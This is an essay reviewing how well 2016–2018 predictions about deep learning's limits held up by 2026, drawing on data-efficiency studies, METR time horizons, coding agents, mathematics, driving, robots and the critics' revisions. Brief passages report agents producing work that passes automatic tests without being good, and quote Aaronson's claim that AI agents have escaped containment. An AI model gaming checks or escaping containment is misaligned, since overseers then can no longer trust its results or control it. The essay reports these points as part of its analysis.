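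The same types of network scored 62% and 67% after training on a similar number of captioned photographs, so they could learn from a dataset of that size. The difference was how well the words matched the pictures. A caption describes its photograph, while a parent may be talking about lunch as the child looks at a shoe. Lin and colleagues measured the match, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.92 for the photographs and 0.01 for the infants' video.

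They tested this explanation by giving photographs the wrong captions. The better network's score fell from 66.5% to 64.6% when half the captions were wrong, to 61.2% when three-quarters were wrong, and to chance when all were wrong. Wrong captions therefore did fairly little harm as long as some captions were exactly right. In real family life, people seldom describe exactly what an infant is seeing. Lin and colleagues suggest that infants get around this by following gazes and pointing fingers, and by remembering what someone mentioned earlier.

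The infants had other advantages over the networks. The 863 hours of recordings equal only about ten weeks of one child's life, at 12 waking hours a day, and they came from several children in different homes. An infant can also reach for a shoe to find out what her mother calls it, which a network cannot do. An earlier study from 2024 did get a network to link some words to objects after 61 hours of video from a single child, so such recordings contain some usable signal. But adding visual input did not improve the language skills of Lin and colleagues' networks, and none of the BabyLM entries trained on images beat the organizers' own models. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, dropped the separate image track partly for that reason.

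### Has the gap narrowed since 2016?

On the blank-start count, the gap has widened for the leading systems. Relative to Patel's figure for a person, GPT-3 used 1,500 times as many tokens (300 billion), and the leading models of 2026 have used at least 50,000 times as many. The gap has narrowed a great deal for some fixed abilities, such as playing certain Atari games. A network trained on 100 million words comes close to people at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But networks trained on that much text still can't do much of what a child can, such as form questions reliably. Networks also learn very little from what an infant sees.

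The number of examples needed to learn a new task has also fallen, though it is uncertain by how much. In 2020, fine-tuning usually required thousands of labelled examples or more. By 2025, networks that had trained on many similar puzzles were adjusting their weights to a new ARC puzzle from three or four examples. But puzzles are an easy case, and Patel argues that models still need enormous numbers of expert examples to learn ordinary office skills.

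The amount of data a model needs in its prompt to learn a new task has changed most. In 2016 no general-purpose network could take on a new task from a few lines of instructions. Ten years later, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than a typical person on almost every level of the ARC-AGI-3 games. The leading models gained the ability to learn efficiently from a prompt by pretraining on far more text than any person could read. The BabyLM results suggest that this ability depends on large amounts of pretraining data, because networks trained on about as many words as a child encounters did not develop it.

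## Systems in use: software, mathematics, driving and robots

A network can be worth building even if it needs thousands of times more data than a person, as long as somebody supplies the data. Several of the critics' predictions were about practical abilities, such as writing a program, reasoning about a new problem, driving a car or assembling shelves. A system in use can prove that such an ability exists, but it gives much less evidence of how the system learned it, because the leading companies keep most of their training data secret.

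### Writing software from a description

In 2017 Chollet said that a deep learning model could not be trained to read a product description and write the code for it. Coding agents, which are language models with access to a computer, now do this routinely. An agent writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and revises the code until the program works or the agent stops without succeeding.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task such agents can handle. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

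chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. The horizon describes how hard a task is for a person. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In November, METR published results from a larger set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take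 a person about a working week.

The individual figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

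METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can score the result. By contrast, a product manager's description usually leaves much for the engineer to work out.

### How agents do at everyday work

OpenAI's reports on its own researchers come closer to Chollet's example. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that its agents could, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarizes a November follow-up, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which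 tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that on September 1 the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Some of the difference may come from Naam's method, which infers task lengths from a general index of benchmark scores. Some delegated tasks may also have been impossible for anyone.

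Agents can have a 12-minute horizon and still finish a third of tasks that take most of a working day. With h at 2.5 hours and b at 0.55, METR's formula gives 80% success at 12 minutes, 48% at just under three hours and 39% at a little under six. That is close to what OpenAI reported. Success at OpenAI seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, and agents also fail a fair number of short ones. This unreliability may matter more to an employer than the length of the longest task an agent can finish.

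Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a stricter test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

An agent can write software from a description even if it fails half its longer assignments, so the limit Chollet predicted for programming is best marked as passed, though by a different method from the one he had in mind. He had imagined a network that produced its answer in one go. An agent can test its code, so its first draft only has to be close enough to correct for the error messages to be useful. This gets around much of his objection that smooth functions are a poor fit for programs.

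### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of the broader claim that deep learning could not reason "no matter how much data" it received. Open problems have no published solutions, so a model cannot have seen the answers in its training data.

One such problem concerned 3-SAT, in which the solver gets a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and must decide whether any assignment satisfies them all. Each condition names three variables and is met if, for example, A is true, B is false or C is true. Checking all assignments of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers knew faster methods, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis the exponent must always grow in proportion to n. They had assumed this hypothesis or a stronger version of it to prove that many other problems are hard.

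In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Both showed that 3-SAT has an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, going from 100 variables to 400 would double it from 10 to 20 instead of quadrupling it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI included a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The solution may therefore have been close to known techniques, even though people had not found it.

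The same month, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries that can be combined and undone, and the simple ones are the building blocks of the rest, much as primes are for whole numbers. Scientific American put the human proof at between 10,000 and 15,000 pages, spread across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In a Lean community (2024) discussion, one participant had said it was hopeless to get people to translate such a long proof into Lean, but thought AI might soon do a decent job because the individual arguments were fairly elementary. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the work in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

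The agents working on the classification had a human proof to follow, and Lean checked whether each step was valid. Their success shows that networks can carry out a very large amount of exact reasoning without losing track. The 3-SAT result is better evidence of invention, because the models had to find something that many researchers assumed did not exist. Chollet's claim about reasoning set no limit on the data, so the 3-SAT refutation counts as a pass regardless of how much training the models had received.

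Marcus can reasonably point out that Lean is the kind of symbolic system he wanted researchers to combine with neural networks. It was essential to Axiom's project, and checkers like it can also provide training feedback. But a proof checker only accepts or rejects proofs that something else has written. It contains none of the mathematical concepts or search strategies that the critics thought engineers might have to build in, so those had to come from the network.

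Checking matters because the models still make mistakes. OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6. The Rundown AI reports that by the next day OpenAI had revised fourteen manuscripts and had withdrawn three others because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Lean would normally reject a proof with such an error, but while many of the proofs came with formal versions, not all did.

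### What these abilities cost in practice and examples

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers produced much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics. In one common method, a model tries the same problem many times and a program marks each attempt. If a right answer scores one and a wrong answer scores zero, a model that gets two of eight attempts right has an average score of 0.25. Training makes each correct attempt more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25, and each wrong attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The usual version also rescales these weights by how much the scores vary.

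If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success in a single attempt. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts and a 99% chance in 500. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, even 1,000 tries will almost always fail.

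Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that a model must already have some chance of finding a solution before trial and error can improve it, and that examples made by human experts provide that chance. Companies therefore hire lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write market research and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. By Patel's account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who also write marking guides and explain their reasoning. The model then makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

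Patel infers much of this from job advertisements and from the billions of dollars a year that the data industry earns. That is good evidence of what companies buy, but weaker evidence of how much data a model needs, because a company racing its competitors may buy more than necessary. Patel also takes the fact that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months as a sign that data drives progress, since developers can copy a rival's outputs more easily than its training methods. But methods also spread quickly through published research and staff who change jobs, which could also explain the short lag.

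A leading model can often use an unfamiliar software library after reading its documentation once, or follow a project's own conventions within a single session. Patel's claim that a pretrained model needs a hundred professors to pick up a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't, is therefore no longer true for smaller additions like these. Developers seem to use so many expert examples to make a model dependable across a whole profession, which is a much bigger task than learning one library.

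Poor sample efficiency matters little commercially if enough people use the trained model. If teaching a model a skill cost $10 million and the model used that skill in a billion sessions, the cost would be one cent per session. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would never earn back the cost of training. Patel makes this point himself and does not treat poor sample efficiency as a barrier to automating common tasks. He is less sure about jobs that keep presenting unfamiliar problems, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

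The critics of 2015 to 2018 overlooked this route rather than ruling it out. LeCun came closest to addressing it when he pointed out how little information a reward carries. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, even if the attempt is thousands of words long. Such marks would teach an untrained network almost nothing about mathematics. They were useful only because pretraining had already produced a model that sometimes found the answer, and because computers could make and mark enough attempts to make up for how little each mark taught.

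### A teenager's 20 hours of driving

Driving is the critics' most familiar example of the gap. Patel notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. By contrast, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports more than 200 million miles with no human driver. Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion miles while supervising its driving software.

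Patel writes that the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. The check of this claim in the table assumes an average speed of 25 miles an hour and 16 waking hours a day.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | over 200 million, driverless | about 10 billion, supervised |
| Multiple of 20 hours' practice | 400,000 | 20 million |
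| Multiple of 16 years awake plus practice | about 90 | about 4,300 |

Patel's figure fits Tesla. Waymo's miles on real roads come to only about 90 times a teenager's waking life. Waymo has also trained its software on billions of simulated miles, and each billion would add about 430 to that ratio. The dispute over whether to count those miles is the same as the one over games that a program simulates internally. Miles are also a rough measure of training data. Waymo's total covers driving by software that could already operate without a person, and leaves out earlier testing with safety drivers.

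Byrnes maintains that no existing algorithm could learn to drive as quickly as a teenager, even after preparation similar to the teenager's earlier life. If one could, he adds, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

A defender of deep learning disagrees, partly because the resulting network might not fit in a car. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at half a byte each. The brain has over 3,000 times as many synapses. If driving follows a scaling law like the one for language models, a network this small needs much more data than a larger one, which could explain some of the gap. Researchers could test this now by having a network too large for a car drive in a simulator.

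The cars also rely on help that a teenager doesn't have. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and uses detailed maps prepared in advance. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo spent more than 15 years reaching its present lead, and that the company says better AI cannot fully make up for poor sensing. Tesla is trying to use cameras alone. Waymo's approach has produced driverless service in the cities it covers, but the extra sensors and maps reduce how much the network has to infer.

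Waymo says its safety data show that its cars already make the roads safer where they operate. The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who often stress the obstacles that slow AI's effects, also describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. Still, progress from a good demonstration to a dependable service was slow. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on autonomous driving from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in 2025 that a Waymo car had given him a perfect ride in about 2014, yet he still thought the technology was nowhere near finished.

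Lake and his co-authors wrote that perfect autonomous driving requires intuitive psychology. No car drives perfectly, so their prediction remains unsettled. Mileage totals can't show whether a network understands that a pedestrian is distracted or has only learned which movements usually come before someone steps into the road. That difference has mattered less for ordinary safe driving in mapped cities than the critics' example suggested.

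### Robots

Robots have made much less progress. Patel writes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but he says this is still not enough for robots to perform complex, open-ended tasks. Such tasks include tidying an unfamiliar kitchen and Marcus's 2018 test of assembling flat-pack shelves from the instructions.

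The comparison is uneven because the operator has a lifetime of using hands and needs only to learn the controls, while the demonstrations have to teach the network much of what it knows about movement. A fairer test would give a network already trained on many robots a few hours with a new one. Still, if a person can do useful work through the robot, its motors and cameras must be good enough for that work, so the problem lies in the control.

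Developers first trained language models on text that people had already written for other reasons. There is no comparable stock of recordings of the force a hand applies to a drawer or a wet plate. Robot developers have to collect such data themselves, and practice is slow because a robot makes one attempt at a time and may break something. Robots are therefore short of training data even if their networks learn as well as language models do.

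### How much depends on checkable answers

One explanation for this uneven record is that deep learning overcame its limits only where a computer can easily check answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. When they had agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

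METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included similar tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

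Hard-to-check tasks might simply be harder in other ways. METR has some evidence that separates the two explanations. In earlier work, it found that agents' results dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. So some of what agents produce passes the test without being good work, as would be expected from training that rewards passing tests.

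But the pattern has exceptions in both directions. By 2023, before training on checkable tasks became central, language models had learned to answer most of Marcus and Davis's common-sense questions. Pretraining and human ratings were enough, even though nobody had a program that could grade a story about grape juice. Conversely, robots still struggle with tasks such as assembling a shelf, even though people can easily see whether the robot has succeeded.

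Inference code, which runs trained models, may also be an exception within software. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Engineers can usually test inference code by comparing its output and speed with those of an earlier version. If an available test were enough, agents should do well on these tasks. They may fail because the tests are slow or expensive to run on large systems, or because they have had little practice with this kind of code.

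Attempts must therefore be easy to run and easy to check, and the model must already succeed some of the time. Programming and mathematics usually meet all three conditions. Household robotics fails at least the first. Waymo and Tesla made driving attempts easier to run by building simulators. Open-ended research has difficulty with all three conditions, because an experiment can take weeks and its value may not be clear until much later.

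People's advantage over AI in research ideas may be shrinking. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment, though one had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

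## How skeptics and defenders revised their claims

As AI systems began to write software and solve open problems, people who had argued over deep learning had to decide what to do about their old predictions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks many skeptics have cheated. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he complains of a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics deny that they ever doubted an ability and then name another one that would really count. He recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues named events that would make them worry, such as AI agents escaping containment or solving one of the Clay Millennium Problems in mathematics, and he writes that those events have now happened.

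Someone whose prediction appears to be failing can withdraw it, narrow it, move the claimed limit to a new ability, credit the success to the ingredient they had said was missing, or leave the claim unchanged. Moving the limit is reasonable if the person admits that systems have passed the old one. Crediting the missing ingredient is reasonable if the person named it beforehand and there is evidence that the system has it. Readers can check both kinds of revision against the prediction's original wording.

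### Lake and Tenenbaum

Brenden Lake has changed his position more than the other critics, partly because of his own experiments. In 2016 he and his co-authors doubted that practice on many related tasks would produce human-like generalization, and described human representations as often symbolic. In 2023 he and Marco Baroni used that kind of practice to teach an ordinary transformer to combine new words systematically.

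Two years later, with Thomas Griffiths and others, Lake argued that modern networks can combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. Those abilities had been some of the best evidence that human thought is symbolic. If a network without built-in symbols has them too, they are no longer evidence that people need symbols. The researchers still thought symbolic systems were useful for describing the problems a mind has to solve, and noted that networks usually train on data that such systems produced.

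Lake has therefore largely withdrawn one inference, from people's abilities to symbols in their heads, but not the gap claim.

Joshua Tenenbaum has changed his position less. He continued to build systems around causal models, from EMPA in 2021 to TheoryCoder in 2025, but some of the knowledge his team once wrote by hand now comes from pretraining.

### Chollet before and after o3

In 2017, François Chollet said that reasoning was out of reach for deep learning with any amount of data. When OpenAI's o3 did well on his puzzles in December 2024, he acknowledged that it could adapt to unfamiliar tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. But he did not conclude that he had been wrong about deep learning. He guessed that o3 used a network to guide a search through many possible chains of reasoning, which would make it more like the program-based systems he had recommended in 2017 than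 like a network that answers in one pass.

Chollet had named this ingredient in advance, so he did not invent the explanation afterward as an excuse. It was still a guess, because OpenAI had not published how o3 worked. His 2017 claim also made no exception for networks that write out their reasoning.

Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, in an edition written more than seven years after the original essay, repeats the essay's argument with few concessions. In a chapter on the limits of deep learning, he describes a language model as a database of small memorized programs that are retrieved by prompting. He calls the model "helpless" when it faces something with no direct equivalent in its training data. According to Chollet, models had grown by four or five orders of magnitude without any progress on this problem.

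He supports this with riddles. If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, her brother has M + 1 sisters, because Alice is one of them. Chollet writes that models tend to answer correctly when the riddle uses the same numbers as online versions, and incorrectly when it uses others. For a few months, ChatGPT also answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the trick question with equal weights appeared many times in its training data. He attributes the later correct answers to patching, and says that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and writing better answers.

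Patching could plausibly explain success on a published riddle, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the private games of ARC-AGI-3. In those games, a deep learning system handled at least one kind of novelty that, by the textbook's account, it should have been unable to handle.

Another of the textbook's examples has held up better. Chollet reports that language models add numbers with only about 70% accuracy unless they run code, because they interpolate between sums they have seen. This is a real weakness in a network that has to produce the answer without intermediate steps, but a reasoning model can avoid much of it by writing down each carried digit.

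### LeCun's ten-year-old argument

Yann LeCun's main claim has barely changed since 2016, when he said that machines would learn most of what they know by predicting raw data. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI. The company is building "world models" meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he said that large language models were useful but would not lead to "real intelligence", a term that, like "true AI" in his 2016 remarks, has no agreed test.

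LeCun made a more specific argument in an interview that a Chinese technology site covered in late November, in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with about two megabytes a second reaching the brain through the optic nerves:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

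He concluded that text alone will never produce human-level AI, because the child has already taken in as much data by sight.

In 2024 LeCun had used a rate ten times as high, which gave the child far more data than the model. The new figure is closer to what measurements on animals suggest, but it changes the argument, because if a child and a model receive similar amounts of raw data, the child's advantage has to come from what the data contain or how the child learns from them. The objection from blind children applies equally to both versions.

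Even if LeCun is right about training on text alone, that wouldn't establish a limit on leading models, which also train on images and practice on programming tasks. His 2022 prediction about the object on the table failed within about a year. He now puts the limit at human-level intelligence, which is much harder to check.

LeCun's criticism of language models is consistent with his earlier defense of deep learning. In 2022 he mocked Gary Marcus for writing that deep learning was hitting a wall. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes LeCun's joke that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. LeCun had already made his prediction about the table by then. He still builds neural networks, but he objects to the data that other companies use to train them.

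### Marcus and the coding agents

Marcus says events have vindicated him. In his February 2025 article, he argued that "pure scaling", adding more data and computing power to the same kind of model, had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought the new reasoning models would help with some problems, especially mathematics and coding, where developers can generate a lot of verified data, but doubted they would do as well in the open-ended real world. Progress has since been fastest in mathematics and coding, as he expected.

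Marcus made his larger claim in April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to a 3,167-line file at its center, made up largely of hand-written if-then rules with 486 branch points. He called the agent "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines neural networks with symbolic methods, and said it worked better because of this, not because of scaling. In a post on X in May, Marcus (2026) described the spread of such designs as "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years. His 2026 paper with Vaishak Belle is titled *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

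Marcus's 2018 wording partly supports him. He wrote that deep learning was "one tool among many" and would need other techniques alongside it. An agent that searches files, runs programs and checks proofs combines a network with other tools. In another post, Marcus insists that he had said exactly this would be necessary, and that critics who remember him only for predicting the failure of deep learning are treating him unfairly.

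The term "neurosymbolic" is used loosely. In *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) write that the field has no generally accepted formal definition, and mention one scheme that lists six types of combination, some of them quite loose. They prefer a strict definition, which requires a principled integration of neural learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning. A file of rules that decides when to run a command or ask the user for permission hardly fits that definition. A system that writes proofs and has Lean check them fits much better, because Lean carries out logical reasoning.

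On the loosest definition, every language model has always been neurosymbolic, because ordinary code passes text in and out of the network. Any working system would have satisfied the forecast under that definition, so the forecast deserves little credit for coming true.

One can test whether symbolic code made the difference by changing the model and keeping the code around it the same, which is close to what ARC Prize does in its standard setup. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 in that setup rose from under 1% to over 80% in nine months, so most of the gain came from better models. The surrounding code also mattered, but the adapters that raised scores further preserved the model's reasoning rather than supplying rules of logic.

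Marcus calls neurosymbolic AI only a starting point and says that trustworthy systems will also need explicit knowledge, better reasoning and models of the world.

Marcus has been less careful about some details. Around the end of 2024, he told Leah Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that generative AI did not work for the formal reasoning needed in chess, or for everyday reasoning. He based this on his early experiment with binary numbers, and said that today's larger networks had the same weakness. That explanation is hard to reconcile with networks that find new proofs. He also said that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in 2022, although his 2018 paper opens with a quotation from Chollet that uses it.

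### The offer to Musk and the bet with Brundage

Marcus has offered to bet money on his views, with written terms. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus listed five things that he said AI would not be able to do in 2029, and proposed a $100,000 bet that Musk would win if AI managed at least three of them. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, report that other people raised the pool to $500,000 within days. Musk didn't reply, so no bet was made.

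Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus. They set out the terms, dated December 30, 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At face value, those odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But both men promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the result mainly decides who picks the charity.

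A panel of judges will decide. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as building one would be feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Some tailoring is allowed, but not ten completely separate systems. The table gives an assessment of each task as of December 2026, but no panel has ruled on any of them.

| Task | 2022 offer | 2024 bet | December 2026 |
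|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the text | Yes | Yes | Open, though easier for current models than film |
| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes | No | Not met |
| Write engaging short biographies without obvious inventions | No | Yes | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | No | Yes | Partly met, in simple turn-based games |
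| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | No | Yes | Open |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Yes | Yes | Open, because agents are not yet reliable enough |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, almost unaided | No | Yes | Not met |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, almost unaided | No | Yes | Not met |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, almost unaided | No | Yes | Disputed, with a strong case from mathematics |
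| Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check | Yes | Yes | Met in substance |

The last task comes closest to a clear success. Marcus and Brundage later relaxed it to correctly converting 20 papers from different areas of mathematics that rely only on results in the formal libraries or close to them. Nobody appears to have run that exact test, but Axiom Math's agents have converted a proof of more than 10,000 pages, so current systems could very likely convert the 20 papers.

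In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". By December, that estimate was too low. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games, Axiom's conversion and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis all came at about the same time as his article or after it. But he is right that several of the tasks require a reliability that nobody has demonstrated.

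Even a perfect record on the seven more ordinary tasks would leave Brundage needing a prize-caliber book, screenplay or discovery to win. The discovery looks like his best chance. The judges would have to decide whether a result in mathematics or theoretical computer science counts as Nobel-caliber science, and how much human help to allow.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November shows how that second question could be answered. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean code that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that Alpöge guided the work for months and that AI could not have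 done it alone. The bet had already specified "little or no human involvement" two years earlier, so his objection was not new. Under that condition, the algorithm for 3-SAT is a better candidate, since Anthropic reports that its model found the core idea with no human input.

Marcus has changed his terms in other ways. In June 2024 he added that a single system had to beat three of the 2022 tasks, which is a natural reading of "general" but was not stated in the original offer. The 2024 list is also much harder. It includes writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, which few people could do, although in 2022 he had defined AGI as intelligence comparable to a person's or beyond it. He and Brundage say that some of the tasks came from an essay on matching leading humans, so the harder tasks were originally meant for a bolder claim. Still, under their bet, success on eight of the ten tasks counts as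 strong evidence of generality, a higher standard than Marcus used in 2022.

In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Gary Marcus an 83% chance of winning his bet with Miles Brundage. But on a related question, they gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed tasks before 2030, the threshold he had set in his offer to Musk.

### What Sutskever conceded

Ilya Sutskever made the most notable revision among deep learning's defenders. He helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, and had been a leading advocate of scaling. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that models generalize much worse than people do. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that an age of research would follow. He thought that making models a hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they could do.

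Sutskever also conceded that reinforcement learning yields relatively little learning for the computing power it uses. He was puzzled that models did so well on tests while having so little effect on the economy, and suggested that reinforcement learning or poorly chosen data might be the cause. This is close to the critics' old complaint that a model can score well even when its learning is shallow.

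He accepted the critique's claim that there was a gap and agreed that current methods lack something, but he rejected the idea that deep learning could not acquire it. He treated poor generalization as a research problem and was optimistic about solving it fairly soon, and he didn't adopt Marcus's view that the answer lay in symbols.

Sutskever's change of position was also smaller than it looked. In 2023 he had already told Patel that if language models proved less valuable than expected, he would guess that reliability was the reason, though he thought this unlikely. His 2025 position suited his interests, because he now ran Safe Superintelligence, a research company that had raised $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals could spend on computing. That doesn't make him wrong, and LeCun has a similar interest in the failure of language models.

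AI improved enormously in the year after the interview. That doesn't show whether he was right about scaling, because the leading companies haven't disclosed how much of the improvement came from larger models rather than new methods.

### Who moved the goalposts

The table classifies the main revisions. It includes Musk because defenders can also rescue a failed prediction.

| Person | Earlier claim | Later claim | Type of revision |
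|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Practice on related tasks may not be enough; human representations are often symbolic (2016) | Such practice can teach systematic generalization (2023); people's abilities are no longer good evidence of symbols (2025) | Narrowed, with one inference largely withdrawn |
| Tenenbaum | Fast learning depends on causal models (2016) | The same, with a language model writing the causal model (2025) | Unchanged in substance |
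| Chollet | Deep learning cannot reason with any amount of data (2017) | o3 adapts to new tasks, probably through guided search (2024) | Success credited to the missing ingredient |
| LeCun | No text model will learn that an object moves with its table (2022) | Text alone will never produce human-level AI (2026) | Limit moved to a new ability |
| Marcus | Deep learning needs other techniques to reach AGI (2018) | Coding agents prove it (2026) | Success credited to the missing ingredient |
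| Sutskever | Scaling is the main route to progress (before 2025) | Scaling will help but not transform AI (2025) | Narrowed |
| Musk | AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 (2024) | AI superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 (2026) | Unchanged, with a later date |

Aaronson's charge fits some of the critics better than others. It doesn't fit Lake, who changed his mind in print and helped produce the evidence against his old view. It partly fits Chollet, who publicly recognized o3's success when it happened but still denies in his textbook that there has been any progress on the problems he identified in 2017. LeCun used "never" about the table, was wrong, and now uses it about a larger and vaguer goal. His failed prediction should have made him less certain about the new one.

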